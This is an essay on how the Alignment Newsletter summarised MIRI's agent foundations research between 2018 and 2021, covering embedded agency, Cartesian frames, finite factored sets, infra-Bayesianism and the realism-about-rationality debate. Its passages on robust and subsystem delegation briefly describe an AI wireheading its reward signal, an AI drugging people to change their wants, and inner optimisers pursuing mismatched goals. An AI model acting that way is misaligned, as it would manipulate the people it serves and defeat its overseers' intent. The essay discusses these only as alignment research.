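# How the Alignment Newsletter covered MIRI's agent foundations research, 2018 to 2021

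## The newsletter and the 2018 Embedded Agency sequence

The Alignment Newsletter was a digest of research on AI alignment, the field that works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Rohin Shah, then a PhD student at the University of California, Berkeley, started it in 2018 and wrote most of it until the last issue in July 2022. Much of it dealt with machine learning, but it also covered agent foundations, the more abstract attempt to describe mathematically what agents are and how they should reason and decide. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a chess program. Agent foundations research took place mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. In autumn 2018, MIRI researchers Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant introduced the subject in a series of posts called *Embedded Agency*,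 and Shah covered every post.

### Origin and rules of the newsletter

The idea for the newsletter came up at a seminar of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Shah's research group, where someone suggested that members take turns collecting new papers for one another. Shah already did this for his own reading and offered to do it for everyone. In *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) he recalled running the digest inside CHAI for just under two months before he sent the first public issue to himself and one test recipient on 9 April 2018. Richard Ngo began contributing summaries that September, and Dan Hendrycks joined soon after to cover robustness. A year later the newsletter had eight active summarisers, all with the option of pay, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Shah later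 joined the AI laboratory DeepMind but still wrote most of the content, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* entry. He apologised for a long hiatus in the title of issue #172, whose audio edition came out on 5 July 2022. The audio edition of #173, the last issue in Shah's index, *Alignment Newsletter* (2018), followed on 21 July.

A typical entry had a summary and an opinion. In issue #149, in 2021, Shah explained how he kept them apart. The summary included only what the authors would agree with, and the opinion gave his own beliefs. He usually left out claims he thought were wrong, but if one was central to the article, he reported it and normally put his disagreement in the opinion. He chose which items to highlight at the top of the issue by asking, "Does it seem useful for most technical alignment researchers to read this?" An excellent paper on the tricks of one technique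 might therefore not be highlighted, because most researchers would never use the technique. Shah described these as habits rather than commitments, and said that the policy had drifted since 2018.

From the start, Shah kept strong criticism of particular pieces of research out of the public newsletter. He wrote in his retrospective that if he disliked a work, there was about a 90% chance he would think better of it after talking to its authors. He also worried that a newsletter read by nearly everyone in the field could spread a mistaken belief, and he did not want to alienate people. He put strong critiques in a private version that only CHAI saw. A mild public opinion of MIRI's work from Shah is therefore weaker evidence of a mild view than it would be from a writer without such a rule.

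### The agent outside its world and the agent inside it

MIRI had set out its programme in a research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, with separate headings for decision theory, realistic world-models, logical uncertainty (how to hold degrees of belief about mathematics one has not yet proved) and several other problems. The 2018 sequence covers mostly the same problems. In a comment under the opening post, *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant, who led MIRI's agent foundations team, called the sequence a "refactoring", a programmer's term for reorganising code without changing what it does. MIRI had earlier presented the problems as a list of things it wished it understood about aligning AI, and it now presented them as parts of one mystery.

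Demski and Garrabrant (2018), in *Embedded Agents*, introduce that mystery with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself because he is not in the game. Emmy is playing real life. She is smaller than her world, so she cannot store an accurate model of it. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so she can change herself and other things can change her. Her own choice is also part of the world she is trying to predict.

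Marcus Hutter's AIXI provides a good theory of Alexei. AIXI is an idealised agent that considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and rewards. It gives each program q a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length, so that simpler worlds count for more, and then picks the action with the highest expected total reward. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment. But no computer program can carry out AIXI's own calculation, so AIXI can never be part of any of the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents "dualistic" and want the kind of understanding of Emmy that AIXI gives of Alexei. The problem of embedded agency is how an agent can reason and act when it is part of the world it reasons about.

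(That AIXI breaks down inside its own world was for years more of a shared conviction than a theorem. Wyeth (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, looked for a solid formal proof, found none, and worked on the question with Hutter; the results came out partly for and partly against.)

The sequence divides the problem into four parts. Decision theory concerns what it means for an agent to choose when its choice is itself a fact about the environment. Embedded world-models concerns how to fit a useful model of the world into an agent much smaller than the world. Robust delegation concerns how an agent can pass its goals on to a more capable successor, which may be its own later self, and subsystem alignment concerns how to keep an agent's parts from working against the whole. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the four parts are entangled and that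 they are separated for convenience.

### The entries in issues #31 and #32

Issue #31 appeared in early November 2018, just after the launch of the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers. The forum opened with daily posts from three sequences, including MIRI's *Embedded Agency*. Shah wrote that he would probably have highlighted every one of these posts. Instead, he gave each sequence its own category and told readers to treat everything in it as a highlight. That included MIRI posts on subjects he said he had thought little about.

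He seems to have worked from the hand-drawn version of the sequence, since he later mentions that Demski and Garrabrant had added slides. According to MIRI's page for *Embedded Agency* (2018), that version is shorter than the written one, and Demski and Garrabrant substantially updated all versions in August 2020. Some of the current text that his summaries leave out may not have been in the version he read.

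Shah gave the opening post three sentences, saying that he had not summarised it much because it was already a good summary, and strongly recommended reading it in full. He mentioned AIXI but left out Alexei and Emmy. He also changed the post's contrast slightly, comparing the embedded agent with "our current AI agents", which model the environment as external to them, whereas Demski and Garrabrant had been discussing theories of rational agency. This made the problem sound more relevant to machine learning readers than it did in the original.

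The entry on decision theory is much more detailed. An agent decides by comparing what would follow from each available action. If it can reason about itself, it may already know which action it will take, and then it is unclear what "would follow" from the others. Shah explained why the two obvious tools, logic and probability theory, fail here. In logic, a false premise implies everything, so an agent certain that it will not take an action can derive any consequence from taking it. In probability theory, the agent has to condition on an event of probability zero, which means dividing zero by zero. Making the agent occasionally act at random avoids the division, but the agent then evaluates the alternative as if its hardware had failed or something had forced it to explore.

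His example was an agent that may take $5 or $10 and takes the $5, because it can prove that taking the $10 would bring it $0. How could it prove such a thing? Shah left that out, and it is the surprising part. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, the article version of the sequence, give the argument. The agent searches for proofs about what each choice pays. If it finds a proof that the $5 pays more, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". Suppose that P has a proof. Then the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. That makes the first half of P true, and the second half is true as well, because its premise is false. So if P is provable, P is true, and the agent can prove this much by reasoning about its own source code. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955,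 states that a system which can prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

A proof of P therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough always takes the $5, so more thinking doesn't fix the problem. Someone who read only Shah's summary could think the agent was just careless.

He ended the entry with updateless decision theory, in which an agent takes the action its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. This handles many of the standard puzzles, but it assumes the earlier self could foresee every situation, and an embedded agent is too small to do that. He headed his opinion with the warning "Ramblings about topics I haven't thought about much". He guessed that people manage by building causal models of some parts of the world, including their own actions, and he was pessimistic about finding a single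 "correct" way to evaluate an action not taken.

World-models were closer to Shah's own field, and he translated more of MIRI's language here than elsewhere in the sequence. The worry is that the true world is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* uses "realizability" for the case where it is, and states exactly what can be guaranteed when it isn't. If an agent initially gives some predictor h the probability π(h), its total prediction loss will never exceed h's by more than log(1/π(h)), whatever the world is like. Little else is guaranteed. The agent's beliefs may swing back and forth forever, and its estimates of hidden quantities may be bad. Shah described the bound in words and called the rest misspecification, a statistical term his readers would have known for a model that cannot match the data under any setting. In his commentary, he listed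 this among the problems that confused him most, because misspecified models also do very badly in machine learning and he saw no approximate fix. He also compared MIRI's question of how models at different levels of detail fit together to hierarchical reinforcement learning, but noted that MIRI cared about contradictions between levels and less about how to learn them.

Logical uncertainty lost more in the compression. Shah reported that it requires uniting logic with probability and that this is "surprisingly hard", but he did not say why. MIRI's text gives the reason. An extension of Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that no computable assignment of probabilities can be consistent with a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. An agent that starts from an inconsistent assignment and updates on each new proof will oscillate wildly instead of settling. Shah also did not mention logical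 induction, a partial answer that MIRI researchers published in 2016.

Shah returned to the post a week later, in issue #32, after Demski and Garrabrant had added 15 slides on 10 November. He summarised the new material, which covers what happens when the world contains other agents who are modelling you. In rock-paper-scissors, if you act on a prediction of your opponent, an opponent who can foresee this will play something else and make the prediction false. No model can then be right, which is a worse problem than leaving the right model out of those you consider. Reflective oracles avoid this problem. They are idealised computers that give random answers where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Shah added that they still assume an agent that knows every consequence of its beliefs.

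The entry on robust delegation in #31 is the most selective. MIRI's *Robust Delegation* asks how an agent can trust a future self whose actions it cannot predict, and describes two problems. Agents that trust their successors because they trust their own reasoning turn out to be inconsistent, while agents that trust without grounds may put a task off forever. Shah stated the question but left out both problems. He noted that the post discusses several types of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises for it, and linked to an earlier article. The written version covers four types and offers a partial remedy, the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction f of a set of trusted actions. If the measure is off by c on average across that set, the agent overestimates its pick by at most c/f.

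Shah wrote that an agent can avoid wireheading, which is seizing control of its own reward signal, if it judges its plans by its current utility function. MIRI's text makes the same point but also describes two remaining problems that Shah omitted. Someone still has to specify that function, and an agent that correctly learns to satisfy human wants might find it easiest to change those wants, for instance by giving people a drug that makes them want only the drug.

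Shah remarked that *Robust Delegation* (2018) was much closer to what he usually thought about, the relation between a human principal and an AI agent. Garrabrant had anticipated that reading in a comment under the forum version, where he conceded that the post is mostly about an initial agent and its successor, and that succession by itself seems a stretch as a fundamental part of agency. For an embedded agent, staying the same over time and building a successor are essentially the same task.

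Demski and Garrabrant's *Subsystem Alignment* (2018) came out too late for #31 and was covered in #32. Its subject is close to machine learning. An agent that searches a large enough space for something that solves its problem may find another agent, whose goal only happens to match its own for the time being. Shah explained this in machine learning terms. Machine learning is a search over functions, so training a neural network could produce such an inner optimiser, much as evolution selected for reproduction and produced humans, who want other things. He agreed "quite strongly" with the argument, and thought inner optimisers quite likely and possibly catastrophic. He was less convinced by the first half of the post, on subagents that an agent creates deliberately, because it seemed to assume that they would all have long-term goals. He offered himself as a counterexample, since he wrote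 the newsletter as a subgoal but did not keep rechecking every word until the email went out. He also posted this opinion as a comment on the post, where Demski and Garrabrant could reply. Oddly, he did not mention a machine learning example that the post itself gives. In a generative adversarial network, two networks train against each other, and training can fail if one becomes too strong, because the other then has nothing to learn from.

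*Embedded Curiosities* (2018), the last post in MIRI's sequence, explains why anyone should work on these problems. Most researchers in the area are motivated by the risk from AI, and want the people who learn to build general AI systems to be able to understand those systems and be confident of how they will behave. The post argues that we are "working with the wrong basic concepts" of agency, because these concepts fail once the agent is part of the world. On this argument, developers who still rely on them when they build powerful optimisers will be in a bad position, and the field is unlikely to fix them in passing, because it is possible to build a mind without understanding it, as evolution did. The post does not connect each puzzle to a disaster, and nobody at MIRI was imagining a future system that fails by being "too Bayesian". It recommends curiosity as a way of working because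 it keeps researchers' attention on what confuses them, whereas looking only for practical impact tempts them to rely on shaky premises to get an answer. But "Intellectual curiosity isn't the ultimate reason we privilege these research directions." In a comment under *Embedded Agents*, Garrabrant compares the relationship between agent foundations and most other alignment research to that between science and engineering.

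Shah's summary keeps nearly all of that argument, including the point that nobody else would find better concepts by default. But it emphasizes curiosity more than the original does. MIRI wrote that the curious attitude "at times" has "some practical advantages". Shah wrote that it is better for this work, and he left out the sentence denying that curiosity is the ultimate reason for the research. In the opinion that followed, he supported curiosity-driven research but was more doubtful than he thought MIRI was that a clean theory of embedded agents exists.

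## New mathematics of agency: Cartesian frames and finite factored sets

After the 2018 sequence, Garrabrant published two formalisms that could be parts of a clean theory of embedded agents. Cartesian frames (2020) describe different ways to separate an agent from its environment, and finite factored sets (2021) describe order in time. Shah devoted a whole newsletter issue to each.

### Cartesian frames in issue #127

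A Cartesian frame is one way of dividing a situation into an agent and its environment. For example, a sports team can be the agent, with the pitch and the opposing team as its environment, or a single player can be the agent, with the teammates as part of the environment too. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, 2020) defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of ways the agent can be, a set E of ways the environment can be, and a function A × E → W that gives the world resulting from each pair. Shah called the members of A and E "options". He warned that frames take choice as basic, so they don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, and that nobody should expect them to yield a method for finding agents inside a neural network.

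His main example was deliberately unnatural, so that readers would think about the rule rather than familiar agents. In it, the agent is the atmosphere, which can trap sunlight or not, and the environment is the ice sheets, which can melt or not.

| | Ice melts | Ice does not melt |
|---|---|---|
| **Trap sunlight** | Hot | Neutral |
| **Do not trap sunlight** | Neutral | Cool |

An agent can *ensure* a property of the world if it has an option that makes the property true whatever the environment does. It can *prevent* the property if it has an option that makes it false whatever the environment does, and it *controls* the property if it can do both. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is Neutral or warmer by trapping sunlight, and it can prevent Hot by not trapping it. But it can't control any property, because every outcome in one row of the table would need to have the property and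 every outcome in the other would need to lack it, and both rows contain Neutral.

Adding two options that are not in Shah's example changes the result. Suppose the atmosphere could also trap sunlight if and only if the ice melts, or if and only if the ice does not melt. The first option always leads to Hot or Cool, and the second always leads to Neutral. The atmosphere can now both prevent and ensure Neutral, so it controls that property.

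It can do this because it can now respond to the ice, and Cartesian frames define observation as this ability to respond. A property is *observable* if, for any two options a and b, the agent also has an option equivalent to "if the property holds, do a; otherwise do b". Applying this to the ice requires a finer description of the worlds, because Neutral does not record whether it was the ice that melted or the sunlight that stayed in. Elsewhere in the issue, Shah uses four worlds, YY, YN, NY and NN, in which the first letter records whether the atmosphere trapped sunlight and the second whether the ice melted. With all four options, the atmosphere has every possible policy for responding to the ice, so melting is observable. With the original two it is not. (The finer description also gives the original atmosphere something to control, namely whether it traps sunlight. What an agent controls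 depends on how coarsely one describes the world.)

Shah took from the sequence the idea that only the environment can control an observable property. Suppose that, for some environment option, a makes the property true and b makes it false. Then the agent cannot have the option "if the property holds, do b; otherwise do a", because that option would make the property false if it held and true if it didn't. A property that only the environment controls is not necessarily observable. In the original table, the environment alone determines whether the ice melts, but the atmosphere can't respond to it.

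Much of the issue concerns agents made up of other agents. In one example, Alice and Bob can each press a red button, and the only two possible worlds are "pressed" and "not pressed". As a team, they have complete control over which world results. In Alice's frame, Bob is part of the environment, so the environment can also press the button. The two individual frames are not enough to recover the team's frame, because they don't show whether a third person, Charlie, could press the button too. The ambiguity disappears if the worlds record who pressed it.

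Frames have no built-in notion of time, and Shah used a game of chess to explain how the sequence works around this. Alice plays white. Her second move can depend on Bob's first, but her first move cannot, so Bob's first move is not observable in a frame that covers her whole game. The solution is to treat Alice's first move as part of the environment. Bob's first move is then observable to the agent that chooses the rest of Alice's moves. Repeating this after each move gives a series of agents that control less and observe more as the game goes on.

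Shah left out the category theory, the abstract mathematics in which Garrabrant wrote most of the sequence, and instead listed some of the technical terms under the relevant parts of his summary. He also left out the general definition of a subagent because he found it too unintuitive. His opinion was favourable. People in AI safety had long discussed where to draw the line around an agent, and he thought that "there hasn't been a nice formalization of this until now". He also saw "real progress" in understanding what it means to observe something.

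He then described one of his tests for whether foundational theory is useful for a particular application, which is whether someone can explain the key results without esoteric mathematical notation. Shah thought the sequence did very well on this test, though the general definition of a subagent did badly. He had skipped most of the proofs but could still reconstruct arguments for many of the theorems, and he found these arguments convincing, though less so than a proof. Doing well on this test is good evidence that the ideas are clear but weaker evidence that they are useful, since a theory can be easy to explain without helping anyone build a safer system.

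### Finite factored sets in issue #163

Garrabrant introduced his next formalism in a talk in May 2021. In the transcript, MIRI's *Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he gives much the same motive as the 2018 sequence, which is to become less confused about agency in order to align advanced AI. Shah began with a motivation closer to machine learning in issue #163, whose audio edition the Alignment Newsletter Podcast released on 8 September 2021. Deep learning finds useful features in data, but existing models of causal inference need someone to supply the features first. Finite factored sets might allow causal inference without that step. Shah combined summary and opinion in this issue and warned that he had interpreted the results more freely than usual.

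A factored set is a set with a list of basic questions about its elements, where each combination of answers picks out exactly one element. Shah's example was a menu of six items, with the questions "What type of food is it?" and "Is it hot or cold?"

| | Hot | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| **Drink** | chai | sprite |
| **Dessert** | lava cake | strawberry sorbet |
| **Savoury** | lasagna | caesar salad |

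Starting letter and number of words also factor the menu; for example, only lava cake starts with L and has two words. Starting letter and temperature do not factor it, because lasagna and lava cake both start with L and are hot. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) counts 61 factorisations of a six-element set, including the trivial one, whose single factor identifies the element. He was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences had no entry for these counts, and added one.

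The *history* of a question is the smallest set of basic questions that settles its answer. Two questions are *orthogonal* if their histories do not overlap. One question is *before* another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history is larger. If food type and temperature are the basic questions, the history of "What type of food is it?" is just that question, while finding the starting letter requires both. Food type is therefore strictly before starting letter. If starting letter and number of words are the basic questions, the order reverses. The order depends on the factorisation, and the hope is that data can rule out wrong factorisations.

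Evidence can enlarge a history. For example, if the basic questions are the values of three bits, the history of the first bit is normally just that bit. If you learn that all three bits are equal, you can no longer change one without changing the others, so the first bit's history becomes all three. In general, the basic questions in a history given some evidence must together settle the original question, and their answers must still be able to vary independently of the answers to the other basic questions.

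Garrabrant's main result, the fundamental theorem of finite factored sets, connects these definitions to statistics. Questions X and Y are orthogonal given Z if and only if, in every probability distribution on the factored set,

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) · P(Y | Z)

A distribution on a factored set assigns probabilities to each basic question's answers separately and multiplies them, so the basic questions are always independent.

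Shah admitted that he did not have "great intuition" for why the theorem holds. He understood each step of the proof, but he still saw it as a series of non-trivial steps. He did not repeat his test from issue #127, but the theorem would score lower on it than Cartesian frames did, since he could explain what the theorem means but not really why it is true. It is fairly easy to show that X and Y are independent if they depend on separate sets of independent questions. To prove the converse, Garrabrant writes the probability of each event as a polynomial in the probabilities of the basic answers. Independence in every distribution then becomes an equation between products of polynomials. Polynomials factor uniquely, as whole numbers do, so each group of basic questions that the evidence has tied together must be irrelevant to X or irrelevant to Y, which means that no basic question can belong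 to both histories.

### Inferring what came first

The established approach to inferring causes from statistics comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A Pearlian model is a graph with variables as nodes and arrows between them, and a rule called d-separation determines which variables the graph makes independent. In slides for a talk, Garrabrant matches the factored set to Pearl's graph, "before" to a path of arrows, and conditional orthogonality to d-separation. The main difference is that Pearl's method starts with a given collection of variables, while Garrabrant considers every question that one could ask about the set. Many of those questions completely determine one another's answers, which Pearl's method handles badly.

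Shah used rain and a wet pavement to show how the models correspond. Pearl's graph has two variables, with an arrow from rain to wetness. The factored set has three basic questions: did it rain, would the pavement get wet if it rained, and would it get wet if it did not? These can all be independent, even though rain and wetness are not. The history of "Is the pavement wet?" contains all three, so rain comes before wetness.

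His example of inference had three bits, X, Y and Z. Y is the "exclusive or" (xor) of X and Z, meaning that it is 1 when exactly one of them is 1, but each bit is also the xor of the other two. Can the data show which bit depends on the other two? Shah gave no numbers, so suppose that X and Z are independent, with P(X=1) = 0.3 and P(Z=1) = 0.4. Then P(Y=1) = 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46.

| Pair | Probability that both are 1 | Product of the separate probabilities |
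|---|---|---|
| **X and Z** | 0.12 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |
| **X and Y** | 0.18 | 0.3 × 0.46 = 0.138 |
| **Z and Y** | 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.46 = 0.184 |

X and Z are the only independent pair. If they are also orthogonal, their histories do not overlap. Y and Z together determine X, so everything in X's history must be in the history of Y or Z. None of it can be in Z's history, so all of it is in Y's. By the same argument, Z's history is also inside Y's. Neither X nor Z is constant, so each has a non-empty history, and Y's history is strictly larger than either. X and Z therefore both come before Y in every factored set that fits the data.

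The theorem concerns independence in every distribution on the factored set, but the data come from only one. To infer orthogonality from independence, you have to assume that the independence in the data is not an accident of the particular probabilities. Fair coins break this assumption. If X is 1 with probability p and Z with probability q, the difference between the last two columns for X and Y is p(1−p)(1−2q). This is zero when Z is a fair coin (q = 1/2), so X is independent of Y as well as Z. Treating both independences as orthogonality would leave X with no history, which is impossible unless X is constant.

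Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored space models*, show how fragile such accidents are. If you toss two fair coins and take their xor, every pair of the three results is independent. If one coin instead has a 51% chance of landing on one side, one of those independences disappears. (They say the biased coin stops being independent of the xor, but it is actually the other coin that does.) They also prove that an independence which survives all sufficiently small changes to the basic probabilities must be structural. Exact accidents are therefore rare, but near-accidents are still a practical problem. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.49, the difference is only 0.005, which would take a lot of data to detect.

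Shah had begun the issue by presenting embedded agency as another application. We could treat "agent" and "environment" as two features of the world and ask how they determine it together. At the end he wrote that "we actually haven't done that yet", beyond a few examples of causal inference. Garrabrant does sketch the application, though, in a section he calls much more speculative than the rest of the paper. In his sketch, an agent observes an event if its choice is independent of whether the event happens, and if that choice makes no difference to anything the agent cares about when the event doesn't happen. The agent can then safely act as if the event will happen. He also notes that a factored set model with two basic questions, one for the agent and one for the environment, is in effect a Cartesian frame. He thinks the new theory captures time in a meaningful way and that Cartesian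 frames mostly don't.

### Later work on the theory

Later work has strengthened the mathematics more than the link to agents. Garrabrant and colleagues restate the theory in terms closer to ordinary probability, give a new proof of the theorem, and show that factored spaces can represent everything that Pearl's graphs can, as well as some things they can't. For example, let X be a long list of measurements, Y their average, and Z the average plus some random noise. Once you know either X or Y, learning the other gives you no more information about Z, but X and Y together do give you information about Z. Under the rules of d-separation, the first two facts would make the third impossible, so no graph can represent all three, but a factored space can. This matters whenever a model contains both fine details and summaries of them, such as the energies of gas particles and the temperature of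 the gas.

*A Theory of Structural Independence* (Mayer, 2024) extends the theorem to infinite sets. Garrabrant had not expected it to hold for all infinite factored sets, and Mayer avoids this problem by fixing in advance which events have probability zero. He also applies the theory to a toy case of causal discovery. If a variable V₁ is independent of the sum V₁ + V₂, and this is not an accident, then V₁ causes V₂, directly or through other variables. The argument is the same as for the three bits, with addition in place of xor. In the April 2025 revision, Mayer still lists wider use in causal discovery as further work. On agents, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest only that a theory of causality across levels of abstraction may help explain systems we understand best through their goals.

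### Infra-Bayesianism in issue #143

In March 2021, between the two issues on Garrabrant's work, Shah highlighted infra-Bayesianism, a different approach to embedded agency by Vanessa Kosoy and a co-author who writes as Diffractor. He wrote that he had finally understood it well enough to summarise, thanks to an interview with Kosoy on the podcast AXRP (2021). Since an embedded agent cannot model its whole world exactly, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave parts of the world unspecified. For example, it might assign probabilities only to every second bit in a sequence. The agent then considers a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst-case expected result. To keep its plans consistent as evidence arrives, it also tracks the value it would have received if the evidence had been different. Shah called this "significant progress" towards a philosophical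 understanding of embedded agency, though he did not yet feel that he understood it better himself. He questioned the worst-case rule because, as far as he could tell, best-case reasoning would give the same results with suitable changes elsewhere, and aversion to risk did not seem a sufficient reason to prefer the worst case. He suspected that many rules would work, and thought that finding out what they had in common would be a more satisfying answer. Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) have since applied the approach to learning agents whose behaviour others may anticipate, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They judge success by the worst case, so their result does not answer Shah's question about why an agent should use that standard.

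## Whether a clean theory of agency exists: Shah's doubts and the replies

In issue #32, Shah doubted whether anyone could write down a clean theory of embedded agents. This was his main disagreement with MIRI. He would not have been surprised if intelligence were fairly specific to its environment. He did not hold this view with much confidence, and he certainly did not want everyone at MIRI to move to applied alignment work.

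Another entry in the same issue shows that Shah still saw value in some abstract theory. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that many theories of ideal reasoning amount to searching a huge space of strategies for the best one, with a procedure that no real reasoner could run. This is like saying that a chess expert approximates the rule "consult all possible chess players and weight them by their past results". The rule may pick similar moves, but it doesn't help anyone build a chess program. Shah agreed about pure search but made an exception for Bayes' rule, which he thought helps even limited reasoners because it gives them a way to weigh hypotheses against evidence. He rejected nostalgebraist's strongest claim, that taking embeddedness seriously would make every theory of this type useless.

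### Momentum and fitness

Shah credited his doubt to Richard Ngo, who introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018, according to *Something like realism about rationality*, a wiki page on the debate. Shah summarised Ngo's essay in issue #25.

Ngo compared intelligence with two other properties, momentum and evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with an exact equation and prove things about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness to make sense of their field, but they can't write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thought nobody ever would, because fitness depends on the organism's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. A realist about rationality expects intelligence to be like momentum, and so finds it natural to think that an ideal decision theory exists, that the evidence determines one correct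 degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no visible harm.

Ngo wrote the essay mainly to explain his position, but he gave one argument for it, which was that the intelligence we find in people, animals and neural networks is messy. A realist could answer that human intelligence copes with many tasks evolution never prepared it for, which suggests an underlying general principle. Ngo replied that an animal can also be fit in a new habitat, and this doesn't make fitness easier to formalise. He was still happy that some people worked on AI safety from the realist mindset, and could imagine coming to share it.

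Vanessa Kosoy, whose infra-Bayesianism Shah later highlighted, defended realism. She thought that reasoning and deciding were so fundamental that they had to have a simple theory. In her view, particular minds are complicated because they are adapted to particular hardware, goals and environments, and because they have flaws. Ngo accepted that we use intelligence to understand physics, but he didn't see why that would make intelligence simple. But Kosoy's account weakens Ngo's own argument, because if a simple theory can have messy instances, both sides should expect messy brains.

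### Demski's reply and Shah's levels

Abram Demski later reviewed Ngo's essay and said he didn't like it. He said his own view of rationality, and MIRI's, was closer to fitness than to momentum, and he thought that giving up realism entirely would hardly change his opinion of MIRI's research. Biologists find fitness important without worrying much about how real it is. In Demski's version of the analogy, MIRI tells biologists that they should want to invent the theory of evolution, and the critics answer that biologists don't need it.

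In reply, Shah listed three claims that MIRI seemed unusually confident about: that we can learn more about how ideal agents reason, that this will let us build AI systems we understand better, and that it will happen in time to affect real systems. He agreed that there was more to learn and partly agreed that it would help, but he did not expect it to come in time. Realism was the best argument he could find for all three, since a theory as exact as physics might lead directly to a design for an AI system. Without realism, he thought it made more sense to study real systems, just as someone who wants to know how antidepressants work would learn more by watching what happens when an animal takes one than by studying reproductive fitness.

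He then tried to state the disagreement without the word "real". People build complicated things in layers. A programmer who writes "x + y" in the language Python can rely on getting the sum and never has to think about the machine code underneath. This works only because the lower layer behaves almost exactly as expected. An imprecise theory can support conclusions one level up, as when the theory of evolution implies that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria, but Shah thought it very hard to build anything two or more levels up. His argument had three premises:

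1. It is very hard to use imprecise theories to build things two or more levels above them.
2. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is two or more levels above MIRI's theories, because machine learning lies in between.
3. MIRI's theories will always be imprecise.

He held all of this "with weak confidence". If the premises are true, MIRI's theories are unlikely to help much in building AGI, however interesting they are.

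Daniel Filan, who later interviewed Kosoy for AXRP, questioned the first and third premises. He argued that the theory of liberalism is far less exact than physics, but people used it to design governments that protected liberty to some degree. Shah counted this as building one level up. Filan accepted that extra layers add risk. For example, if a design has five layers and each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the whole design has a 59% chance. But he argued that if a mathematical theory has known margins of error, the next layer can allow for them, just as a computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail. Shah doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful. As far as he knew, theories of why deep learning generalises to new data gave no useful margins for its main successes.

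Demski argued that safety requires a different kind of confidence. A security engineer needs an argument that the system is secure, based on a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true, but she does not need an exact model of every attacker. A theory of agency could support such an argument without predicting behaviour precisely. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be about the system someone actually builds, and that it is hard even to state them in terms of a theory two levels below it. This is a serious problem for Demski's argument if AGI comes from ordinary machine learning, but a less serious one if the theory changes how people build AGI.

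The two also differed about how badly things would go without better theory. Demski was pessimistic about getting it in time, but he was far more pessimistic about managing without it, so he worked on the assumption that there would be time. Shah was much more hopeful. In an interview in August 2019, he gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about the long-term future. His main reason was that AI would probably develop gradually, so researchers could correct problems as they appeared. He conceded to Filan that if AI made a sudden jump, and everything had to be right beforehand, approaches that depend on experiment would look worse, but even then he was not convinced that MIRI's approach would be right.

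Ngo changed his objection after reading Demski's review. He had thought MIRI was asking how intelligence works, but now understood it to be asking what intelligence is. People knew a lot about how electricity behaves in circuits before they knew it was a flow of electrons, but they needed to know that to solve some puzzles. He still thought MIRI was looking in the wrong place, because it mostly studied perfect rationality, the limit of ever greater intelligence. One organism can be fitter than another, but the idea of a "perfectly fit" organism makes no sense, and perfect rationality might not either. Demski had some sympathy with this, but answered that MIRI had inherited the ideal from Bayesian decision theory and was trying to make it more realistic. Logical induction, for instance, is about how a reasoner with limited computing power can improve its beliefs, although the method still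 needs an enormous amount of computation.

### Would an imprecise theory be enough?

In June 2020 Issa Rice, writing as riceissa (2020), in *Plausible cases for HRAD work, and locating the crux*, separated the question of whether a precise theory exists from the question of whether MIRI's work needs one. HRAD stands for "highly reliable agent designs", a name for MIRI's programme. Rice described three possible arguments for making it the top priority in alignment:

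| What the research would produce | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Less confusion about reasoning, with or without exact mathematics | An imprecise theory helps to align AGI |
| A precise theory from which to build an agent from the ground up | Such a theory exists, and it helps to align AGI |
| A precise theory that predicts what any given agent will do | Such a theory exists |

Only one of these three arguments has to succeed, but each assumes that directly aligning machine learning systems is not promising enough. A critic must therefore either reject all three or argue that the direct work is promising enough.

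Rice thought that MIRI's researchers mostly relied on the first two arguments. Demski had written that he didn't believe in "a true rationality out there in the world" and worked on agent foundations because he was still confused. But MIRI's favourite precedents, such as the work of Turing and Shannon, were exact mathematical theories. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the first two arguments sounded about right and that he didn't expect anyone to have the universal predictor during the critical period when AGI is new. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, said that he was mainly working towards that predictor and expected the problem to be solvable. David Manheim objected to Rice's definition of a precise theory as one that works two or more levels up. He argued that every move to a more abstract level loses information, and that a good theory lets you calculate how much. He and Rice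 later turned the debate into a paper, *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (2022), which describes HRAD as "one of the most controversial and ambitious approaches" to AI safety.

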